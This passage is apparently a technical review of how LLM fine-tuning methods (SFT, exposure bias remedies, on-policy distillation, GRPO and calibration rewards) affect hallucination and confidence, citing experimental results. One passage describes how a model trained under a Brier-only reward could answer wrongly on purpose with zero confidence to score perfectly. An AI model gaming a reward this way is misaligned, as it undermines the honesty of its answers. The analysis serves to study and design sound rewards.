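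Training on the larger model's dataset increased wrong answers by an average of 125%. Averaged over the five passes, the student gave 7,043 right answers and 704 wrong ones when trained on its own dataset, compared with 7,830 right and 1,491 wrong when trained on the larger model's. It therefore gained 787 right answers and 787 wrong ones, all on questions it would otherwise have declined. Among the questions it answered, the error rate rose from 9% to 16%.

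The second model gives more right answers, but a user who regards a wrong answer as worse than no answer should prefer the first. The experiment also can't show that unfamiliar facts caused the change. The larger model knew more, so its dataset contained fewer "I don't know" answers, and a student trained on fewer abstentions would probably abstain less regardless of the facts in the other examples. Training on a dataset built from the small model's knowledge, with enough abstentions removed to match the number in the larger model's dataset, would have separated the two explanations.

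Commercial developers have adopted the principle of fitting the data to the model being trained. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3, a later family of Meta models, applied such findings in instruction tuning by making sure the examples agreed with what the model had learned in pre-training.

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, found no significant difference between training a model on its own data and training it on data from a much stronger teacher. They wanted a system that answers customers' questions from a Samsung television manual. Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 416 questions and answers based on the same 208 sections of the manual, and GPT-4o cleaned up both sets. Lewis and colleagues then trained one copy of Llama-3 on each set. On 534 questions written by people, 88.8% of the self-trained model's claims agreed with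 the manual, against 89.6% for the model trained on GPT-4o's data. Human judges found hallucinations in 7 of 100 answers from the self-trained model, 9 of 100 from the GPT-4o-trained model, and 13 of 100 from Llama-3 before fine-tuning.

The knowledge argument predicts roughly this result, because the prompt included the relevant section of the manual and neither teacher needed to supply facts from memory. With so few test answers, the human judges could also have missed a modest difference. Because GPT-4o corrected both datasets, the experiment compared two ways of using GPT-4o more than independence with imitation.

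In a further test, Lewis and colleagues held authorship constant by making two training sets, each with half its examples from Llama-3 and half from GPT-4o. They measured how predictable each question and answer was to the original Llama-3. The first set used each writer's examples where they were most predictable relative to the other writer's, and the second used them where they were least predictable. Training on the first set gave 91.0% supported claims, compared with 88.3% for the second. The difference was statistically significant and larger than the effect of the choice of teacher. Because the facts were in the manual either way, Lewis and colleagues suggest the cause may be exposure bias, the mismatch between the text a model continues in training and the text it continues when it writes on its own.

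## The case from exposure bias

Lewis and colleagues suggest exposure bias as an explanation for their result. Exposure bias concerns how a model continues its own writing, regardless of what it knows. During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it. If it predicts a wrong token, the training software substitutes the correct one before the next prediction, a procedure called teacher forcing. After training, the model's wrong tokens stay in place, so it has to continue from text unlike any in its training data.

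Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the argument in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They describe teacher forcing as a "comfort zone" in which a model never learns to recover, so that one error leads to a cascade of hallucinations. Their position paper doesn't measure the effect.

Schulman's argument supports training on answers that leave out facts the student doesn't know, which a filter can produce by deleting the student's mistakes. To address exposure bias, though, the training text should keep those mistakes and show the student how to continue from them.

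### One wrong step in a hundred

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, the study of how to copy an expert's behaviour from examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the number of errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a learner copies an expert through a task of T steps. In the situations the expert gets into, the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε. Each wrong step counts as one error.

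The learner first leaves the expert's path at step t with probability at most ε. Nothing in its training data covers what comes next, so in the worst case every remaining step is wrong, and leaving at step t costs T − t + 1. Adding up the possibilities gives

expected wrong steps ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than εT², the form in which the result is usually quoted.

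Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derive a better bound for a learner that has an error rate of ε in the situations it gets into itself. Imagine a series of runs. The expert takes every step in the first run. In the second, the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest. In the third, the learner takes two steps, and so on until it does the whole task. Each run gives the learner one more step than the run before. That step adds to the cost only if the learner gets it wrong, and then by at most some amount u, because the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding the T differences gives

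extra cost ≤ u × T × ε.

With an error rate of 1%, the results depend heavily on what happens after a wrong step.

| After a wrong step | Expected wrong steps out of 10 | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The learner is back on course at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| The next slip puts the learner right again | 0.5 | 28.7 |
| Every later step is wrong | 0.5 | 37.2 |

The first row is the linear bound with u = 1. The second uses a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on sequence prediction, T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2. In the third, the chance that step t is still right is 0.99^t, and 37.2 is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over all 100 steps. Lengthening the task from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the errors by ten in the first row and by about seventy in the third. For 100 steps, the bound εT² is 100 errors, which is already the maximum possible.

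The linear result requires three assumptions. The learner must reach the 1% error rate on its own path, which may be harder than reaching it on the expert's because its own path includes stranger situations. An expert must be available to say what to do in those situations. The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If it can't, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. For example, a writer can correct a wrong birthplace in the next sentence, but a proof built on a false lemma stays wrong unless the writer goes back.

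Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), puts the second assumption to use:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train the learner to copy it.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and return to step 2.

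After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the version that does best on a validation test. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

Scheduled sampling, a 2015 method for text, was meant to provide the same benefit without an expert. It randomly replaces some of the correct earlier words with the model's own predictions, but the target remains the next word of the original text. Suppose the original says that a bridge "opened in May 1912", and the model predicts "1912" after "in". The altered text reads "opened in 1912", but the target is still "1912", so the model learns to write the year twice. DAgger doesn't have this problem, because the expert sees the altered situation before answering. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) also notes, citing Ferenc Huszár, that scheduled sampling violates the statistical framework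 behind the standard training objective.

### Whether errors accumulate in practice

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked what error rate a given number of demonstrations produces, and concluded that pure imitation works better than its reputation suggests. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, they bound the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at any point in the task. With a fixed number of demonstrations, this bound doesn't rise with the length of the task. Leaving the path can spoil at most T steps, so the bound on expected damage grows in proportion to T. In the example, the error rate per step would fall below 1% as the task got longer, because longer demonstrations contain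 more information.

Foster and colleagues show that asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions. But their result requires a learner that can copy the expert exactly, which a small student can't do with a much larger teacher. The result is also weaker for experts that choose at random, as language models do when they sample. Quadratic growth is then possible again in the worst case, unless mistakes are recoverable. The older argument therefore still partly applies to distillation.

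Experiments on language models have also produced conflicting results. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the expert, and measured how far the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 diverged from it while writing up to 512 tokens. The total divergence grew almost in proportion to the square of the text's length. It was 39% larger than it would have been without error accumulation when the model sampled normally, and 61% larger when it always chose the likeliest token.

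He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found almost no effect in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They had a model trained on Wikipedia continue either real text or text it had written. If errors accumulate, the model should do better after real text, and its advantage should grow with the length of the opening. They compared the two conditions using BLEU, which measures how many short phrases a text shares with reference texts. The ratio of the scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 tokens. The model produced reasonable sentences even when the researchers shuffled the words of the opening. These texts were shorter than those Arora and colleagues used, which may explain part of the disagreement.

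Neither experiment measured whether the generated text was true. A model can return to grammatical text after an error and still get the facts wrong. In one of He and colleagues' samples, the model continues its own text about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, with a fluent account of him flying Japanese Zero fighters just after the war.

Schmidt questions whether exposure bias is a separate problem. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so training a model to predict each word from correct earlier text is the standard way to fit it to sentences. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would write perfectly. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalize to unfamiliar text, and the proposed remedies work as regularization: they discourage a model from fitting its training examples too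 closely. If Schmidt is right, there is nothing special about training on a model's own text, and any training that improved generalization would help in the same way.

### Medical translators and religious texts

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, directly tested the link between exposure bias and hallucination. They trained baseline German-to-English translation models on medical text with teacher forcing. For comparison, they trained these models further with minimum risk training, in which the model writes four candidate translations of each sentence and learns to favour those closest to a reference translation. They tested both versions on medical text and on four other domains: IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was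 at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

| Training | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, other domains | BLEU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| … then minimum risk training | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| … then minimum risk training | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

(Label smoothing is a regularization method that discourages extreme confidence in any one token.)

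On medical text, the baselines hallucinated only 1% to 2% of the time, so there was little to improve. Wang and Sennrich did not report a medical hallucination rate after minimum risk training, but BLEU barely changed.

To look for the mechanism, they took sentences from the other domains and compared the probability a baseline model gave to each token of the correct translation with the probability it gave to each token of a random medical sentence. The correct translation was more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally likely. Once the model had begun a sentence from a medicine leaflet, the German source had little influence on what followed. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." After minimum risk training, it produced "We have found it."

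This is good evidence that exposure bias contributes to hallucination when a model is far from its training data, but about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because minimum risk training changes both the training text and the objective, scoring whole translations instead of single tokens as teacher forcing does. Applying the same objective to candidate translations written by another model would have shown how much the source of the text mattered.

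Ullah and Mohanta (2022), in *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning*, tested two remedies on captions for videos similar to those in training. Their hallucination score measures how far the objects and actions in a caption are from those in human captions, so lower is better. The score was 7.02 with teacher forcing, 7.01 with scheduled sampling, and 6.98 with professor forcing, which trains a model to behave internally the same way when it generates text as when it reads correct text. By contrast, changes to how the model processed the video had cut the score from 10.57 to 7.02. The result agrees with Wang and Sennrich's finding that exposure bias matters little on familiar material, though sceptics can also cite it. It also fits Schmidt's view, since poor generalization does the most damage on unfamiliar material.

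### Defending an early mistake

Exposure bias could explain how a model behaves after its first error, but it can't explain the first error itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training data contained none. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues studied how ChatGPT and GPT-4 behave after a first error.

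Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models couldn't reliably work out the answers in a single step, but they began their responses with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%. They supported their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

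Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors, including all of those about senators. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a claim that it could recognize as false when asked separately about 95% of the time. Reasoning first makes a model less likely to commit early to a false claim, but it doesn't teach the model to abandon one it has already made.

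Schulman's argument doesn't cover these errors, because the model had the knowledge it needed. Selecting training answers for familiar facts would not remove them. Training on the model's own text might not help either. Unfiltered answers would include the false justifications, so training would reinforce them. Rejection sampling would discard nearly every answer that began with the wrong word, keeping only the rare ones in which the model corrected its mistake. The model would learn to begin correctly more often but would get almost no practice at recovering.

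Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on examples of backtracking, in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the correct solution. The model could write the wrong solution itself, but if it rarely retracts anything, someone else would have to write the retraction. The example would then combine the model's own mistake with an off-policy correction.

### The basic on-policy distillation algorithm

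On-policy distillation gives the student guidance on its own mistakes without anyone having to write corrections. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out the basic algorithm, GKD. The developer chooses a teacher, a student, a collection of prompts with stored answers, a measure of divergence (such as forward or reverse KL) and the fraction λ of training text that the student should write. Each training step then works as follows:

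1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is at most λ, take a batch of prompts and have the current student write the answers. Otherwise, take a batch of prompts with their stored answers.
3. Run the teacher and the student over each answer. At every position, both models assign probabilities to the next token, given the same prompt and the same preceding text.
4. Calculate the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each position, then average it over the answer and the batch.
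5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce this average, treating the answers as fixed text.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary distillation on stored answers. With λ = 1, it is fully on-policy, and the loss is

L = average over prompts x and student answers y of (1/N) × Σ D(teacher ‖ student | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

where N is the length of the answer, D is the chosen divergence, and the sum runs over positions n = 1 to N. The student needs to write passable answers from the start for the teacher's feedback to be useful, so Agarwal and colleagues begin with a student that has already gone through SFT.

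The fully on-policy version closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher model as the expert. If the student makes a mistake at line three, the teacher's probabilities at line four show how the teacher would continue from that mistake. Unlike scheduled sampling, the method recalculates the target to fit what the student wrote. It differs from DAgger in that the teacher supplies probabilities for every possible token instead of one correct action, and the student trains on fresh answers instead of an accumulating dataset.

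This answer to exposure bias works only as well as the teacher can recover from the student's errors. If the teacher would defend 13 × 745, it gives high probability to the defence, and the student learns to copy it. Lu's frying-pan example showed a milder version of this problem, because the teacher did not penalize the student's wrong final answer. The teacher may also have had little training in continuing text that contains a weaker model's errors.

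### What the experiments measured

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5 models, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students of 77 to 800 million parameters. Training on the student's own text generally improved task performance in summarization, translation and arithmetic more than training on stored text did, including when both used the same divergence. They warn that distillation alone might not make summaries more faithful to their documents, because large teachers also hallucinate. To improve faithfulness, they added a reinforcement learning reward from a model that judges whether the document supports the summary. Giving distillation more weight relative to this reward made the summaries more like human ones but reduced the gain in faithfulness.

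Much of the later work on larger models measures only task accuracy. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 65.4% on a mathematics competition after on-policy distillation and 57.1% after SFT. They tested only mathematics and programming. *The Illusion of Certainty* describes earlier on-policy distillation research, including methods whose teacher has seen the answer, as "overwhelmingly capability-centric".

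Two 2026 papers address truthfulness or honesty more directly, but neither isolates exposure bias. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) had GPT-5-Mini grade the factuality of students' answers from 0 to 100. On one set of instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 53.0 with the proposed method and 52.1 with a rival. The methods differ in their training loss, so the result doesn't show whether student-written text is better than teacher-written text. *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to pass honesty from a supervisor model to students, some larger than the supervisor. Each student first goes through SFT on examples of honest behaviour, so its final honesty reflects both off-policy and on-policy data.

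*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) separates mistakes in procedure from missing facts. In synthetic tasks, four student models learned from a teacher that had either a new skill or new facts. With the skill teacher, the share of the students' own answers that were exactly right rose from near zero to above 95%. With the fact teacher, it never rose above about 30%. The remaining errors were concentrated at points where the answer depended on a fact the student lacked. At those points, the teacher gave the right digits high probability, while the student spread its probability over several candidates. A reader would not see this uncertainty, because the digits the student sampled would look as certain as the teacher's.

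## The case that the training objective matters more than the source of the data

The arguments from missing facts and exposure bias both concern the text a model trains on. A third argument is that the training objective matters much more than who wrote the answers. Rejection sampling fine-tuning and RLVR can begin with the same attempts by the same model, but fine-tuning raises the probability of a fixed set of answers, while RLVR raises the probability of whatever earns the highest reward. On this view, a model's confidence moves towards the level the objective favours.

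### One question under three objectives

Suppose a model often has to say which of two conditions, A or B, explains a short list of symptoms. A is right in 60% of cases and B in 40%, and nothing in the text distinguishes the A cases from the B cases. The model answers A with probability p and B otherwise.

SFT on a representative sample of cases, in which 60% of the training answers are A, maximizes the average log-likelihood

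0.6 × ln(p) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p).

Suppose A is the right answer in 60% of the training examples and B in the other 40%, and the model gives A a probability of p. The average loss, −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), is lowest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The model's probabilities then match the 60/40 split in the data, so they are calibrated. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.85, compared with 0.67 at 0.6, because its loss would be very high on the examples where B is right.

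A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p.

Accuracy keeps rising until p, the probability the model gives A, reaches 1. Raising p from 0.6 to 1 increases accuracy from 52% to 60%, which helps someone who only wants the most likely answer. But the model then gives A a probability of 100% when A is right 60% of the time.

The third objective has the model state a confidence q with its answer, and subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. For a model that always answers A, the average reward is

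0.6 − [0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²].

A stated confidence of 1 earns 0.20, 0.9 earns 0.27, and 0.6 earns the maximum, 0.36. The model can always give the more likely answer and still report honestly how often it is right.

The SFT result depends on the training answers being representative. If a teacher always writes the more likely answer, every training answer is A, and SFT produces the same 100/0 split as the correctness reward. So on this view, the data still matters because of how often each answer appears in it, rather than who wrote the answers.

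The correctness result holds only when the model can't tell the cases apart, since certainty is justified when it can. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that putting all the probability on one correct answer maximizes a correctness reward. Their appendix shows that any spread over several correct answers earns the same reward, so the reward permits this collapse but doesn't require it. They expect harm on new questions that resemble the training ones but have different answers, because the model stays nearly certain.

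### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known illustration of the problem is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterward. The first plot fits the derivation, since pre-training is likelihood training. The second is harder to interpret because it shows only the end of post-training, and because GPT-4's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that people preferred rather than answers that passed a correctness check.

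Ma and colleagues tested a correctness reward directly, using a common RLVR algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each question, then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. During this training on maths problems, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on AIME24, a 2024 competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to its written solution. As Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, this measures how likely the text is, so some of the rise could come from more uniform wording. Ma and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, and averaged both measures over five sets of maths problems.

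| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO, token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Before GRPO, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell on both measures because accuracy rose, but discrimination got worse on both, and for stated confidence it ended barely above chance.

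Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence grew, using a version of ECE that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their definition it can't exceed ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248, so they probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. The loss of discrimination is a more reliable finding than the growth in overconfidence.

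Training with a correctness reward did almost no harm to calibration when confidence was measured a third way. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, sampled several answers to each question and measured confidence by how closely the answers agreed in meaning. They trained three models with a correctness reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and tested them on four sets of factual questions. Average ECE went from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model, from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model, and from 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model. AUROC hardly changed for Mistral and Qwen and rose slightly for Llama. The derivation shows where a correctness reward leads if training continues long enough, but a particular run may stop short of that. Outside HotpotQA these runs barely changed accuracy either, so they may have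 trained the models too little to change confidence much.

### The same data under three objectives

Xie and colleagues compared the objectives most directly. ECE fell in their GRPO and DPO models mainly because accuracy rose. They also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B with SFT, using the same data and 1,600 steps for each of the three methods.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
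| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT cut ECE by almost 80% and was the only method that clearly improved discrimination (AUROC). The abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" overstates the result, because AUROC fell only under DPO. Qwen3-4B's developer had also already trained it with GRPO, so the experiment shows that further reinforcement learning didn't repair the model's calibration, not that it damaged a well-calibrated model.

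The detailed results for the TriviaQA question set closely match the derivation. Xie and colleagues divided the questions into ten equal groups by confidence, which is the probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer. The table shows the four groups around the middle, with each group's average confidence followed by its share of right answers.

| Tenth, from least confident | Before training | GRPO | SFT |
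|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 98%, 34% right | 0%, 30% right | 31%, 23% right |
| Fifth | 100%, 45% right | 1%, 44% right | 46%, 44% right |
| Sixth | 100%, 59% right | 96%, 67% right | 64%, 64% right |
| Seventh | 100%, 74% right | 100%, 79% right | 78%, 81% right |

The GRPO reward was 1 when the model's "Yes" or "No" was correct. The best policy under that reward is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" otherwise. Consistent with this policy, the GRPO model's confidence jumps from 1% to 96% as accuracy passes 50%. Before training, the jump came when accuracy was only about a third. GRPO moved the jump to the correct threshold but kept confidence all-or-nothing, while SFT produced graded confidence that follows accuracy.

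Graded confidence is useful when a system must decide whether to look something up. Xie and colleagues had a model search for documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose almost any balance between fewer searches and higher accuracy.

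The comparison is limited because the SFT data included direct labels of correctness. For maths and trivia, some examples showed the model an answer and gave "Yes" or "No" as the target, and the test measured confidence on those tasks in the same way. GRPO and DPO received the same labels as rewards and preference pairs, so the labels alone don't explain why SFT did better. But the result doesn't show that SFT on ordinary answers, without such labels, would calibrate a model.

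The study also doesn't isolate the source of the data. Its training answers mixed benchmark labels with the model's own filtered solutions. GRPO learned from fresh attempts while SFT used a fixed collection, so they differ in data source as well as objective. Comparing SFT with DPO is cleaner because DPO's preferred answers were the same ones SFT trained on, but its rejected answers were crude, either a random wrong label or, for maths and trivia, an empty string. In one test, Xie and colleagues replaced the model's own maths solutions with the benchmark's, but they report only the effect on accuracy.

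### Soft labels from a teacher

If the objective determines confidence, outside data might reduce overconfidence when it comes with the right target. Distillation in its older sense provides such a target with soft labels, the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token. In the 60/40 example, ordinary SFT shows the student A in some cases and B in others, and the student learns the split by averaging over many similar cases. If it sees a few cases many times, it can instead memorize each one and become certain of them all. A calibrated teacher's soft labels give the 60/40 split in every example.

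In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue for soft labels using the example "The student did well in …", which could continue with "physics", "maths" or "assignments". Ordinary training treats one continuation as right and all the others as wrong, which they say makes models overconfident. Xie and colleagues say that SFT produces calibrated models. Both claims can be true if calibration depends on having enough similar examples to reflect the true frequencies.

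Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, with and without soft labels from a larger model in the same family. They then had each model summarize news articles and used a classifier to check whether each article supported its summary. The table gives the share of summaries that were supported on two sets of articles, with soft labels at the highest weight they tried.

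| Student | BBC, SFT only | BBC, soft labels | CNN/Daily Mail, SFT only | CNN/Daily Mail, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 73.8% | 76.2% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 79.2% | 80.9% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0% | 77.6% | 92.3% | 92.5% |

All six differences favour soft labels, but they are small, and a second hallucination detector rated the Llama-2 summaries slightly worse with soft labels than without. The Llama-2 student also trained on text its teacher had written, so only the other two rows isolate the effect of the labels. These tests measure whether summaries are faithful to an article, not whether the model's confidence is accurate, so they support the claim about overconfidence only indirectly.

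The method also depends on the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a student may inherit a poorly calibrated teacher's faults, and a teacher whose training pushed it to 100/0 has no 60/40 split to pass on. Even a well-calibrated teacher may be rightly sure of a fact the student doesn't know, and training the student to copy that certainty would recreate the problem Schulman described.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

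Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned the third objective into a training method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

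Both terms are necessary. Under the Brier term alone, a model could answer wrongly on purpose, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. With both terms, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average when the model states its confidence honestly. In the example, A earns 0.36, B earns 0.16 and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

The Brier score works because its penalty is never larger than 1. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, would not work. An honest answer of A would then average 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

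*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates the RLCR reward to how users decide whether to accept an answer. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t, which is higher for more cautious users. The user then scores 1 − t if the answer is right and −t if it is wrong. The average score over all values of t from 0 to 1 is exactly half the RLCR reward. Training on the reward therefore makes a model useful to people with different tolerances for error.

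Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them. They compared RLCR with a plain correctness reward and with a separate classifier trained to predict when the correctness-trained model was right.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
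| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row is almost exactly the 100/0 outcome. The model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and 46% of the others, and its ECE was 0.37 and 0.46 respectively. Together with an AUROC of 0.50, this is consistent with a model that assigns nearly 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than half of it on the other questions.

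The reward affected calibration more than the extra reasoning did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its HotpotQA ECE fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

The source of the data had a large effect in one variant. Before RLCR training on maths, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by an uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. On tasks other than maths, this lowered ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also cut accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the 47.8% the model had scored before any training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its abilities.

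A reward that is highest at the honest confidence doesn't guarantee that training will teach the model to state that confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports training Qwen3-14B with a similar reward on trivia questions. Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. SFT of the same starting model on confidences taken from the probe reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model samples, so a model that nearly always writes about 0.9 may sample 0.6 too rarely to learn that it would get a higher reward. The paper describes these runs as lightly tuned, so they show only that the method can fail.

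### Whether calibration rewards cost accuracy

Damani and colleagues proved that honest confidence requires no loss of accuracy at the maximum of the RLCR reward, and they found almost no loss on the tasks they trained on. Later groups that used RLCR as a baseline usually found a larger loss. The table compares RLCR with a plain correctness reward.

| Source | Model | Task | Correctness reward | RLCR | Change |
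|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Maths | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Qwen3-8B | Science questions | 74.5% | 65.8% | −8.7 |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% | −3.8 |
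| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Olmo-3-7B | Science questions | 59.7% | 53.4% | −6.3 |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Olmo-3-7B | Tool use | 68.4% | 60.6% | −7.8 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Maths | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 58.1% | 55.3% | −2.8 |
| Yu, Niu and colleagues | Llama | Factual questions | 44.9% | 40.5% | −4.4 |
| Yu, Niu and colleagues | Mistral | Factual questions | 44.3% | 41.0% | −3.3 |
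| Yu, Niu and colleagues | Qwen | Factual questions | 33.8% | 35.6% | +1.8 |

Accuracy fell in ten of the eleven later comparisons, typically by three or four points. The largest loss comes from *The Illusion of Certainty*, which proposes CaOPD, a calibration-aware form of on-policy distillation, and compares it with RLCR. All four later groups were proposing alternatives to RLCR, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline, so the table probably overstates the accuracy loss. But losses this consistent across groups, tasks and models are unlikely to come from tuning alone.

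Some of the loss seems to come from having to state a confidence. In Ma and colleagues' maths tests, the correctness-trained model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to give a confidence. RLCR, which always gives one, scored 56.5%. Compared with the correctness-trained model when both gave a confidence, RLCR did better on three of the five problem sets and worse on two AIME competitions. The biggest gap was on AIME24, 40.0% against 32.8%, or about two of its 30 problems.

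Fan and colleagues provide the most careful estimate, because they repeated each run with three random seeds. They measured losses of 2.4 and 2.8 points, each a little under two standard errors. The loss on their tests is probably real but small.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

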